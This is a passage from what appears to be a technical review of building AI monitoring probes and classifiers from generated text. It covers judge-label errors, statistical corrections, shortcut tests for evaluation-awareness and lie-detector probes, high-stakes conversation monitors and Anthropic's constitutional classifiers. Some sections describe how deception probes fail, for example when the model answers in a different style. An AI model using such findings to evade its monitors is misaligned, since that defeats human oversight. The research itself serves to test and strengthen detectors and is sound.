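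McKenzie and colleagues checked by hand the labels that GPT-4o gave their test conversations. Several of them rated 20 texts from each of six datasets, with two people rating each text. They agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time. If GPT-4o were always right and each person independently made mistakes 13.3% of the time, two people would agree in 0.867² + 0.133² = 77% of cases, close to the observed 77.6%. Other explanations could also fit, such as GPT-4o sharing people's biases. The researchers had already removed ambiguous texts from these datasets, so agreement on unfiltered traffic would probably be lower.

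### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time, and 5% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the detector's mistakes. With two possible labels, the detector appears right when both it and the label are right, or when both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The detector therefore appears to be 90.5% accurate. Even a perfect detector would appear to be only 95% accurate. A detector that was right 99% of the time would score 94.1%, so the label errors also shrink its lead over the first detector from 4 points to 3.6.

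Wrong labels do more damage at a strict threshold. Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts labelled negative, but 20 of them are really positive. A perfect detector scores those 20 above all the true negatives. At a false-positive rate of 1%, only ten texts labelled negative may exceed the threshold, so it must exclude half of the mislabelled positives. If these resemble the correctly labelled positives, the threshold will exclude about half of those too, and the perfect detector will appear to find only about 50% of positives.

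Errors that the detector shares with the labels have the opposite effect. If d is the detector's error rate, e is the label error rate and s is the share of texts on which both are wrong, then

apparent accuracy = 1 − d − e + 2s

If d and e are both 5% and the errors are independent, s is 0.25% and the apparent accuracy is the 90.5% above. If the detector has learned to repeat most of the judge's mistakes, s might be 4%, and the apparent accuracy rises to 98%, although the detector is still right only 95% of the time. This can happen when the same model labelled the training and test text, or when two models with similar errors did.

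In training data, random errors do less harm than systematic ones. If a random 5% of the texts in each class belong in the other, each average moves slightly towards the other class, and the difference of means becomes

(1 − 0.05 − 0.05) × (true difference) = 0.9 × (true difference)

If the labelling errors are random, the concept direction is shorter but points the same way. If the mislabelled texts have something in common, such as all being polite refusals, the direction also tilts towards or away from polite refusals.

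### Evidence on labels made by models

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of whether a drug causes side effects, in which an annotator labelled 10,000 patient records. The true effect was 1.0. An annotator that was right 85% of the time and made random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators with systematic errors were right about 94% of the time but led to worse estimates. One missed side effects mainly in patients who took the drug, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed them mainly in the comparison group, which gave 1.43. Similarly, a judge that overlooked failures when users were impatient would distort any comparison of a model's behaviour towards patient and impatient users.

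Yang and Wang found the same problem in real data. They had eight models score pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with human scores, but between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. A model's agreement with the human scores was a poor guide to how close its estimate would be to the original. The scores from gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.73, but Gemma-3-27B, with a correlation of 0.65, came closest to the original effect.

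Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 social science tasks and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses. With the original labels as the reference, the strongest models' labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest models' labels for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one.

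The risk was highest for results close to the threshold for statistical significance. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so rewording the judge's instructions may not help much. These results concern hypothesis tests, and wrong labels may matter less when training a probe. The results are more relevant when a researcher uses judge labels to claim that one detector beats another by a small margin.

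### Correcting an estimate with a few human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many labels from a model with a few from people. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average by taking the model's average over the whole set and subtracting its average error on a sample that people have labelled:

estimate = mean of f over all N texts − mean of (f − Y) over the n human-labelled texts

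Here f is the judge's label and Y is the human label, each either 0 or 1. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 drafts fit their intended label. A judge accepts 88% of them. People then read a random sample of 200:

| | People: fits | People: doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: fits | 164 | 16 |
| Judge: doesn't fit | 4 | 16 |

In the sample of 200 drafts, the judge accepted 180 and people accepted 168, so the judge's acceptance rate was 6 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the judge's 88% acceptance rate on all the drafts gives a corrected estimate of 82%. This is lower than the 84% estimate from the human labels alone because the sample seems to have been slightly better than average, as the judge accepted 90% of it but only 88% of all the drafts.

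The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

The difference f − Y is 1 for 16 drafts, −1 for four and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 20/200 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of f is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.0964/200 + 0.1056/10,000), or about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the human labels alone. Getting the same precision from people alone would take about 270 labels, so using the judge avoids about 70 readings, a modest saving. If the judge had disagreed with people on only six drafts, accepting five that they rejected and rejecting one that they accepted, the margin would be about 2.5 points, and people alone would need to read about 850 drafts to match it.

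A poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ that the researcher calculates from the data. If λ is 0, the method ignores the judge, and if λ is 1, it gives the original estimate. In the example, λ would be about 0.7 and the margin about 4.2 points.

An older correction uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of fitting drafts it accepts, and its specificity, the share of non-fitting drafts it rejects:

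estimate = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 164/168 and specificity is 16/32, which gives an estimate of 80%. The specificity comes from only 32 drafts, so it could easily be wrong by 10 points or more. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction in large samples.

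A judge's error rates can depend on which model wrote the text. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. A value of 0 means the marks carry no information. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, correcting both models' scores with the error rates measured on one model's answers led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. A researcher who changes generators should therefore have people label a new sample and use it to measure the judge's error rates again.

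The human-labelled texts must also be a random sample of the full set. If people read only the drafts that look suspicious, the judge's average error on those drafts won't match its average error on the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't influence which examples people label, although newer versions relax this assumption.

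Corrections can make a hypothesis test miss real effects. Baumann and colleagues tested two related methods and found that they reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction.

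None of these methods identifies which labels are wrong. In the example, the researcher would learn that about 1,800 of the 10,000 drafts don't fit their labels, but would still have to find them before using the set for training. Keeping only the drafts that the judge accepts would help, but 16 of the 180 accepted drafts in the sample were wrong, so about 9% of the remaining labels would also be wrong.

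## Testing whether the probe learned a shortcut

A probe can score perfectly on held-out generated text without having learned the concept, even if every label is right. The held-out text usually comes from the same prompts as the training text, so it contains the same shortcuts.

### How a shortcut produces a high score

Suppose a generator writes 500 high-stakes messages and 500 low-stakes ones. The word "urgent" appears in 90% of the high-stakes messages and 10% of the low-stakes ones. A rule that calls a message high-stakes whenever it contains "urgent" gets 450 messages right in each class:

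accuracy = (450 + 450) / 1,000 = 90%

Several such cues together can be mistaken for near-perfect understanding. If five words each follow the same pattern and occur independently within each class, a rule that labels a message high-stakes when it contains at least three of them is right 99.1% of the time. Real users may write differently. If "urgent" appears in 20% of real high-stakes messages and 10% of real low-stakes ones, the one-word rule's accuracy falls to (20% + 90%)/2 = 55% on equal numbers of each.

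The difference of means also picks up the word. If "urgent" adds a fixed amount to a message's activations, the positive average contains 90% of that amount and the negative average contains 10%, so subtracting them leaves 80% of it in the concept direction.

A probe can also learn length, tone, format or the writer's style as a shortcut. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a set of 400 prompts that researchers use to study evaluation awareness (whether a model represents that someone is testing it). The "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real users' requests, so the two classes differ in format and writer as well as in the concept being probed.

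### Word counts and early layers

The quickest test is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the count of each word in a text. It runs in seconds and needs no activations. On the evaluation-awareness prompts, Noël found that such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993, against 0.515 with shuffled labels. Words such as "choice" pointed to testing, and words such as "write" and "message" pointed to deployment. Text length alone gave 0.595. On a set of harmful and harmless requests used to study refusal, word counts again gave 0.993 and length alone gave 0.799.

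A high baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but the probe may not use it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) reports that a classifier detected a real cue in synthetic training data, but that trained models showed no measurable difference in how much they relied on it. Editing the text is a simple way to check a probe. If adding "urgent" to low-stakes messages sharply raises their scores, the probe depends on that word.

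Comparing the probe with a word-count classifier is more informative on text whose wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a query requires, then tested them on 220 queries with misleading surface cues. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for classifiers that used short word sequences or sentence embeddings, so the probes had learned something that those classifiers missed.

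A low baseline score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes to distinguish honest answers from deliberately false ones. On the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, a classifier based on weighted word counts scored about 0.48, no better than guessing, while the probe scored 1.00. But the probe's score fell to chance when the model was asked to answer in a different style.

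The next test is to train the same probe on an early layer, which takes little extra work if the researcher has already stored the activations. Early layers have done little processing, so a high score there suggests that the words or the prompt nearly reveal the label. In Kumar's study, AUROC passed 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of layers on all four models. Kumar suspected that these layers were encoding the system prompt, which contained the instruction to lie or not, and so chose the best layer from the remaining 70% of the network. But later layers can carry the same information, so skipping the early ones doesn't remove the shortcut.

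A low score on early layers is only weak evidence that the probe hasn't learned a shortcut, because some shortcuts take a lot of processing to compute. One example that matters for lie detection is whether a reply complies with an instruction.

### Pairs that share a topic or user turn

Pairs take more work because the researcher needs new test text. Three of Checkervarty's four test sets for harmful replies pair each request with one positive and one negative reply, like the instruction-following pairs described earlier, so recognising the topic doesn't help the probe tell the replies apart.

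A pair rules out only the features that its two members share, so the replies can still contain a shortcut. One of the three sets pairs harmful replies with refusals written from a template, and a probe that had learned only to recognise refusals could score perfectly on it.

### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise, using labels that have no meaning. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by memorising which word had which tag. They defined

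selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorising random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual method of limiting such networks, did not reliably help.

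Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

Later work questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task gives each word one fixed random tag, unlike natural language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with one with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the model's activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

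Shuffling labels has a more serious limitation as a test for shortcuts. If a researcher shuffles the labels of the 1,000 messages, the word "urgent" is no longer associated with either label, so the control probe scores about 0.5. The original probe then looks highly selective even if it relies entirely on "urgent".

Shuffling labels only among examples that share a suspected shortcut feature tests whether a probe has learned more than that shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could have scored well by detecting an activation's position and predicting the usual success rate there. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes' AUROC was still higher, by an average of 0.28 on one model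 and 0.26 on the other.

Similarly, the researcher could shuffle labels among the messages that contain "urgent" and, separately, among those that don't. The control probe could then still reach an AUROC of 0.90 by using the word. If the real probe scored 0.99, only 0.09 of its AUROC would come from anything other than the word.

A concept direction made by subtracting averages needs a slightly different control. Noël randomly swapped the positive and negative examples in some of the pairs behind a published evaluation-awareness direction before averaging, which produced a direction with no consistent meaning. The published score was the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, so even a meaningless direction could score well by chance at one of the layers. Across four models and two prompt formats, the meaningless directions scored 70% to 116% as high as the published ones. A researcher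 who picks the best layer for a direction should also pick the best layer for the control.

### Test sets where the shortcut runs against the label

The most demanding test reverses the shortcut. If "urgent" appears in 10% of the positives and 90% of the negatives, the one-word rule is right only 10% of the time. An AUROC near 1 then means the probe relies on the concept, and one near 0 means it relies on the shortcut. A score near 0.5 is ambiguous because the probe may be using both or neither.

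*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applied this test to probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The usual training data contrasts benchmark questions with casual requests from users. The median benchmark question was 248 characters long and the median request 113, so Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew an equal number of requests for each bin. A second model then rewrote users' requests as benchmark questions, for instance by adding four answer options.

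The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. Giving requests a formal, academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout. Some rewrites initially contained answers added by the rewriting model. Before Devbunova removed them, the probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites, which made the shortcut look weaker than it was.

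Devbunova then trained a new probe on both formats in both classes, and it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. However, the test and training examples came from the same sources, so the new probe may have learned to recognise sources instead of formats. For instance, the casual "evaluation" examples were all opening lines from one dialogue benchmark.

### Personas that deny facts

Von Klinski and colleagues ran the most thorough shortcut test of lie detectors. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict established facts. Five are from the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five are fictional, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. The prompts described the persona but did not tell the model what to answer.

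Each question had a yes/no answer, and the persona's answer would contradict the facts. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question in a short sentence, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. A judge removed pairs that didn't clearly disagree, and the first author checked the rest by hand. The final set has 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses (1,486 questions × 3 models × 2 roles).

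In this first version, the system prompt reveals the label, which gives the probe an obvious shortcut. The researchers therefore made a second version that puts both the true and false answers under the persona's prompt. For example, the statement that the Moon landing was real now appears in the conspiracy theorist's turn. A probe can no longer use the system prompt to tell the answers apart, and the true answer is also less likely than the false one and goes against the prompt.

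Three more test sets isolate possible shortcuts:

- **Likelihood.** Models usually find true statements more probable. In this set, a long quiz awards points for wrong answers, and the model sees many rounds of wrong answers before a new question. The wrong answer was the more probable one in every pair.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with the character.
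- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The true answer is in round brackets and the false one is in square brackets, so only the false answer follows the instruction.

von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes and a chat version of one of them. Most came from work described in earlier sections. Two did not: Zou and colleagues' probe contrasts facts stated under honest and untruthful instructions, and Cundy and Gleave's uses true and false replies to the same prompt. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for ranking true answers above false ones:

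| Training examples | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions (Zou) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
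| Characters with a reason to lie or not (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to one prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no (Anthropic) | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
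| Facts plus disobedient true answers (von Klinski) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most probes scored well with their own prompts. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 under the shared persona prompt, so it usually ranked the false answer as the truer one. On the compliance set, every earlier probe scored below 0.5 except the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, which often ranked answers in the wrong order in other tests.

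Moving an answer to a prompt that didn't produce it makes the answer off-policy, which might have caused the drop. To check, the researchers put both answers under the helpful assistant's prompt instead. One answer in each pair was still off-policy, but the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99, so the persona prompt had caused its failure, not off-policy text in general.

The pattern of failures varied between models. Cundy and Gleave's probe scored 0.99 on compliance on Gemma 3 but 0.03 on Llama. On Gemma 3, it also slightly outperformed the researchers' own probe under the shared persona prompt (0.93 to 0.90). A probe design that passes on one model therefore needs to be tested again on other models.

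von Klinski and colleagues built their own probe from simple true and false statements, negated versions of them, and questions with a forced answer. For the forced questions, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", for instance, when the correct answer is "Yes". The training set includes both replies and labels them by factual correctness, so the true reply is always the disobedient and improbable one. Adding these questions raised AUROC on the Llama compliance set from 0.11 to 1.00 and under the shared persona prompt from 0.89 to 0.98.

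The perfect compliance score is weak evidence on its own, since the training examples reversed the same shortcut as the test. The persona results are more convincing because no training example involved a persona. However, the probe performed less well on fictional worlds. On Gemma 3, for example, its AUROC for the Harry Potter wizard was only 0.69 under the shared prompt.

A probe can pass all three shortcut tests and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on the tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but 0.17 under the shared persona prompt. It must have relied on some other shortcut, and the researchers don't know which.

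### Whether a persona can lie

These results depend on calling the flat-earther's answers lies. A common definition of lying, which Kretschmar and colleagues use in *Liars' Bench*, is stating something one believes to be false. In role-play, it isn't clear whose belief counts.

von Klinski and colleagues use the belief of the default assistant. They asked each question five times under the helpful assistant's prompt, and treated an answer as the model's default belief if it gave that answer consistently. Anything that contradicts this belief is a lie by their definition, even if the persona would agree with it. Their reason is practical: a user sees the same falsehood whatever the model's internal reason for producing it. They accept that such replies aren't clear examples of deception.

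The objection is that role-play often deceives nobody. A novelist who asks for a flat-earther's monologue wants false statements, so a detector that flags them as lies would raise a false alarm. If lying is defined by what the character believes, the flat-earther's answers are sincere, and a character who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 lies by answering 42. The labels in the persona-belief set would then be backwards, and the feature that von Klinski and colleagues treat as a shortcut would be the concept the probe was meant to learn.

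Evidence from model internals partly supports the default-belief definition. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed its statements much more than its representation of truth. But the persona had some effect on that representation, since for all 15 historical personas, truth-probe scores fell less for falsehoods the figure would have believed than for falsehoods the figure would have rejected.

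Training can make the role harder to separate from the model. When challenged on a false claim it had made in character, a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on in-character answers defended the claim 14% of the time, while a version with more extensive character training did so 62% of the time. "Pretence" describes the first model's claims better than the second's.

The right definition depends on what the detector is for, so no experiment can settle it. A company worried about false medical advice may want to flag the medieval physician's answers, whereas a researcher looking for intent to deceive probably shouldn't flag them. Whoever defines the label has to specify whether it covers such answers before anyone can decide what counts as a shortcut.

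### Training on varied styles

Kumar trained probes on answers to 1,000 factual questions, using one system prompt to request honest answers and another to request deliberately false ones. On ordinary text, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 for Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

Kumar then added an instruction to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a robot or a five-year-old. Both honest and false answers used the style, but the probes' average AUROC fell to 0.65, 0.76, 0.61 and 0.49 from the smallest model to the largest. According to Kumar, the probe did no better than chance on the largest model because that model followed the style instructions most faithfully, which overwrote the cues the probe had learned.

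New probes for the 4B and 27B models were trained on ordinary answers and four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic). On the other four styles (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic), they averaged 0.979 and 0.983 respectively. Sarcasm remained the hardest, at 0.94 and 0.93.

The varied training text accounts for only part of the rise from 0.49 to 0.98. The 27B experiment also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained only on ordinary answers already averaged 0.92 on the four unseen styles. Varied styles therefore added about 0.06, which is still a worthwhile gain.

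Varying the styles probably removed one shortcut and left another. Every false answer followed an instruction to give a false answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting that instruction. In 29% to 41% of cases, the answer meant to be false still contained the correct one. The original probes scored these failed lies almost the same as successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively at 4B, and 0.998 and 1.000 at 27B. Kumar concludes that the probes detected the deceptive prompt, whether or not a lie followed, and that the probes trained on varied styles may have learned to detect the same thing more robustly.

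A program separated failed lies from successful ones by searching for the exact reference answer, so the split is rough. It counted one reply as a successful lie because the reply used "World War II" instead of "WWII". A better test would use the same system prompt for honest and false answers, as von Klinski and colleagues did. If the probe's score fell sharply in that test, the probe would have been detecting the instruction.

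### Remedies and what they miss

*Rebalancing* makes a suspected shortcut equally common in both classes. In the "urgent" example, 50 positives lack the word and 50 negatives contain it. Taking 50 messages from each of the four combinations of word and label removes the correlation but leaves only 200 of the 1,000 messages. With generated text, it is better to request 400 more positives without the word and 400 more negatives with it, which gives 450 of each combination.

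Rebalancing works only for features that the researcher has thought of and can measure. After the researcher balances the word "urgent", the probe may rely on "immediately" instead. Balancing several features at once also takes many combinations, with 64 for five yes/no features and a yes/no label. Rebalancing may make no difference if the probe wasn't using the feature. When Checkervarty balanced the shape of conversations, such as the number of turns, in 43 generated sets, AUROC changed by an average of 0.002, which was within the margin of error.

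*Contrast pairs* remove every feature that the two texts share, including ones nobody has listed. Cundy and Gleave's probe learned from pairs of replies to the same prompt, and its score barely dropped under the shared persona prompt on Llama. But it scored 0.03 on compliance, which shows that pairing can miss a shortcut. If the true reply in each training pair is also the more obedient one, pairing leaves that shortcut fully intact.

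*Varied style* makes a probe less dependent on how the text sounds, but the probe can still rely on a cue that stays the same in every style. The wording of instructions needs to vary too. Noël wrapped identical tasks in 36 combinations of evaluation and deployment wording, and calculated a direction for each. Directions from different tasks with the same wording had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different wordings. Across four models, the correlation between a model's size and its evaluation-awareness score ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the wording. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably would take about nine wordings, even on generous assumptions.

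*Projecting out* an unwanted direction removes it from the activations or from the concept direction. If u is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1, then

w ← w − (w·u)u

The researcher can estimate u, the direction of the unwanted feature, from neutral texts that differ only in that feature, such as length. In the first section, the concept direction w was (3, 1), and text length may have affected the second number. If text length lies along (0, 1), removing it leaves (3, 0). If it lies along (0.6, 0.8), w·u is 2.6 and removing it leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has only 57% of w's magnitude, so the projection may have removed some of the concept too.

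Projection can also show that a probe doesn't rely on a suspected shortcut. Kumar tested whether the deception probes were only detecting entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. Removing the part of the activations that correlated with entropy lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. The same probes were still vulnerable to changes of style, so ruling out one shortcut doesn't rule out others.

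Removing a single direction may not remove the feature, because a model can represent it in several directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", and in Boxo and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, new probes still worked after many directions had been removed. After projecting out length, the researcher should train a new probe to predict length from what remains. If it succeeds, the concept probe can still use length.

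## Results on real conversations

Most detectors trained on generated text will have to work on text that people wrote or that came from real use of a model. To measure how much accuracy a detector loses when trained on generated text, a researcher can train one version on generated text and another on real text, then test both on the same real examples.

### Measuring the cost of generated text

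Suppose the AUROC scores are:

| Training text | Test text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | Generated | 0.99 |
| Generated | Real | 0.91 |
| Real | Real | 0.94 |

The detector trained on generated text scores 0.08 lower on real text than on generated text, but only 0.03 of that drop comes from training on generated text. The other 0.05 arises because the real examples are harder to classify, even for a detector trained on real text. Without that detector's score, a researcher can't tell whether training on real text would have prevented the drop.

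By this measure, training on generated text instead of real text lowered the score on film reviews in *ZeroGen* by 2.9 percentage points, although the generated set was eight times as large as the real one. It lowered the AUROC of Checkervarty's probes by about 0.05 for high-stakes situations, 0.09 for harmful replies and 0.14 for instruction following, even with 590 examples from a detailed prompt.

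The comparison can exaggerate how much worse a probe performs when it is trained on model-written text instead of real text. Checkervarty's real training and test examples came from the same datasets, so a probe trained on the real examples could also learn the peculiarities of each dataset. This advantage is fair if the researcher could have collected labelled examples from the traffic that the detector will monitor. If the only real examples come from somewhere else, training on one real dataset and testing on another gives a fairer comparison.

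Anthropic, Google and the Japanese company Rakuten have all used some generated text to train detectors for live products. None of their papers compares these detectors with versions trained only on real text, partly because suitable real examples are scarce or private.

### The high-stakes probes

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect conversations in which a model's reply could have serious consequences. Because GPT-4o relied on telltale words when they asked for messages directly, they divided the work into stages:

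1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. Each prompt specified a topic, the people involved and a factor that determined the stakes, such as permanent harm. In one pair about teachers and students, a class finds dead fish near a chemical plant, while another class is losing interest in its composting project.
2. GPT-4o wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two messages as similar as the situations allowed. The prompt also set the tone, the style, the language (English, French, German or Hindi) and a length of roughly 20 to 200 words.
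3. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message and its own confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8.
4. The researchers trained a word-counting classifier and removed the messages that contained the most misleading words.

The paper reports that a word-counting classifier still labelled the roughly 8,000 training messages with 88.9% accuracy. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, and "minor" and "delightful" to low stakes. The researchers did not report how well a probe trained on the first, simpler messages would have done, so it isn't clear how much the extra stages helped.

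They trained six types of probe on Llama-3.3-70B's activations and tested them on text from six outside sources:

| Test set | Contents | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations between users and a model | 2,984 | 276 |
| ToolACE | Generated conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 | 804 |
| MT Samples | Doctors' reports | 604 | 785 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |
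| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 | 23 |

The generated training messages averaged 99 tokens, so the test sets differ a lot from them in length as well as content. But some of the test sets don't resemble the conversations a monitor would see. ToolACE is synthetic, and the two medical sets and the social media posts contain no messages to an AI model. GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, and the researchers again removed ambiguous cases.

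The probe that learns a weight for each token had an average AUROC of 0.916 on the six sets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out generated messages. It did about as well as fine-tuned or prompted language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. Larger prompted models did better. The best was Llama-3.3-70B itself, but the paper gives its average AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

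At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe found 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor found 55%. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 100,000 conversations are high-stakes. The probe would find 430 of them and the monitor would find 550, but each would also wrongly flag 990 others, so neither is good enough to block conversations on its own.

Scores at such a strict threshold are also imprecise on small test sets. Only 43 of the MTS Dialog examples are low-stakes, so a single unusual one could determine the threshold.

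McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a first filter and passing uncertain cases to a language model. This combination often matched the performance of the language model alone with a third to half of the compute. For example, sending a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B monitor only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain worked as well as sending it every case.

### What the high-stakes probes learned

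A classifier trained on weighted word counts from the same generated messages did much worse than the probe on the outside datasets. The probe had therefore learned more than the vocabulary of the training text, but it still relied on some individual words. It rated a message about fetching a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency".

Other errors came from kinds of text that the training set lacked. The probe did worst on the mental health posts, where it gave false alarms on very short ones without context. It also missed cases in ToolACE where the stakes depended on who was using the model. For example, looking up a share price is routine for most people, but a mistake could be costly if a trading company relies on the answer.

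McKenzie and colleagues took probes already trained on generated messages and trained them further on extra examples from four of the six test sources. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved performance significantly, and with more examples the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B monitor. This experiment was the closest they came to measuring how much performance is lost by training on generated text.

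Starting from a probe trained on generated messages worked better than training on real examples alone, even with 256 of them, although the advantage shrank as the number of real examples grew. Training on the generated and real examples together worked slightly less well than training on the generated ones first.

Some of the improvement may come from learning how GPT-4o rates these datasets. People who checked GPT-4o's labels agreed with 87% of them overall, but with only 75% for the Aya prompts, many of which depend on cultural knowledge. For a new concept, a researcher could have people label 32 conversations from the intended traffic in an afternoon, and label more for a separate test.

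### How Anthropic turned written rules into classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are language models fine-tuned on examples generated from a "constitution", a list of the types of content to block or allow.

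The constitution for chemical weapons lists harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and three groups labelled harmless: ordinary chemistry, such as school experiments and cleaning products; everyday subjects, such as gardening; and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. Labelling this last group harmless presumably teaches the classifier to recognise the specific danger instead of bad intentions in general.

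The researchers turned the rules into training examples in several steps:

1. A model without the usual safety training wrote requests for each category, then wrote harmful and harmless replies to them.
2. A second, prompted model removed any refusals.
3. The researchers had the text translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.
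4. A model wrote further jailbreak attempts.
5. The researchers added ordinary requests and replies collected from contractors, without using customers' conversations.

Adding human-written text only to the harmless class could teach the classifier that text in a generator's style is harmful. The generated harmless examples reduce this risk. Tests on harmful requests written by people are also important, because a classifier that had learned this shortcut would miss them.

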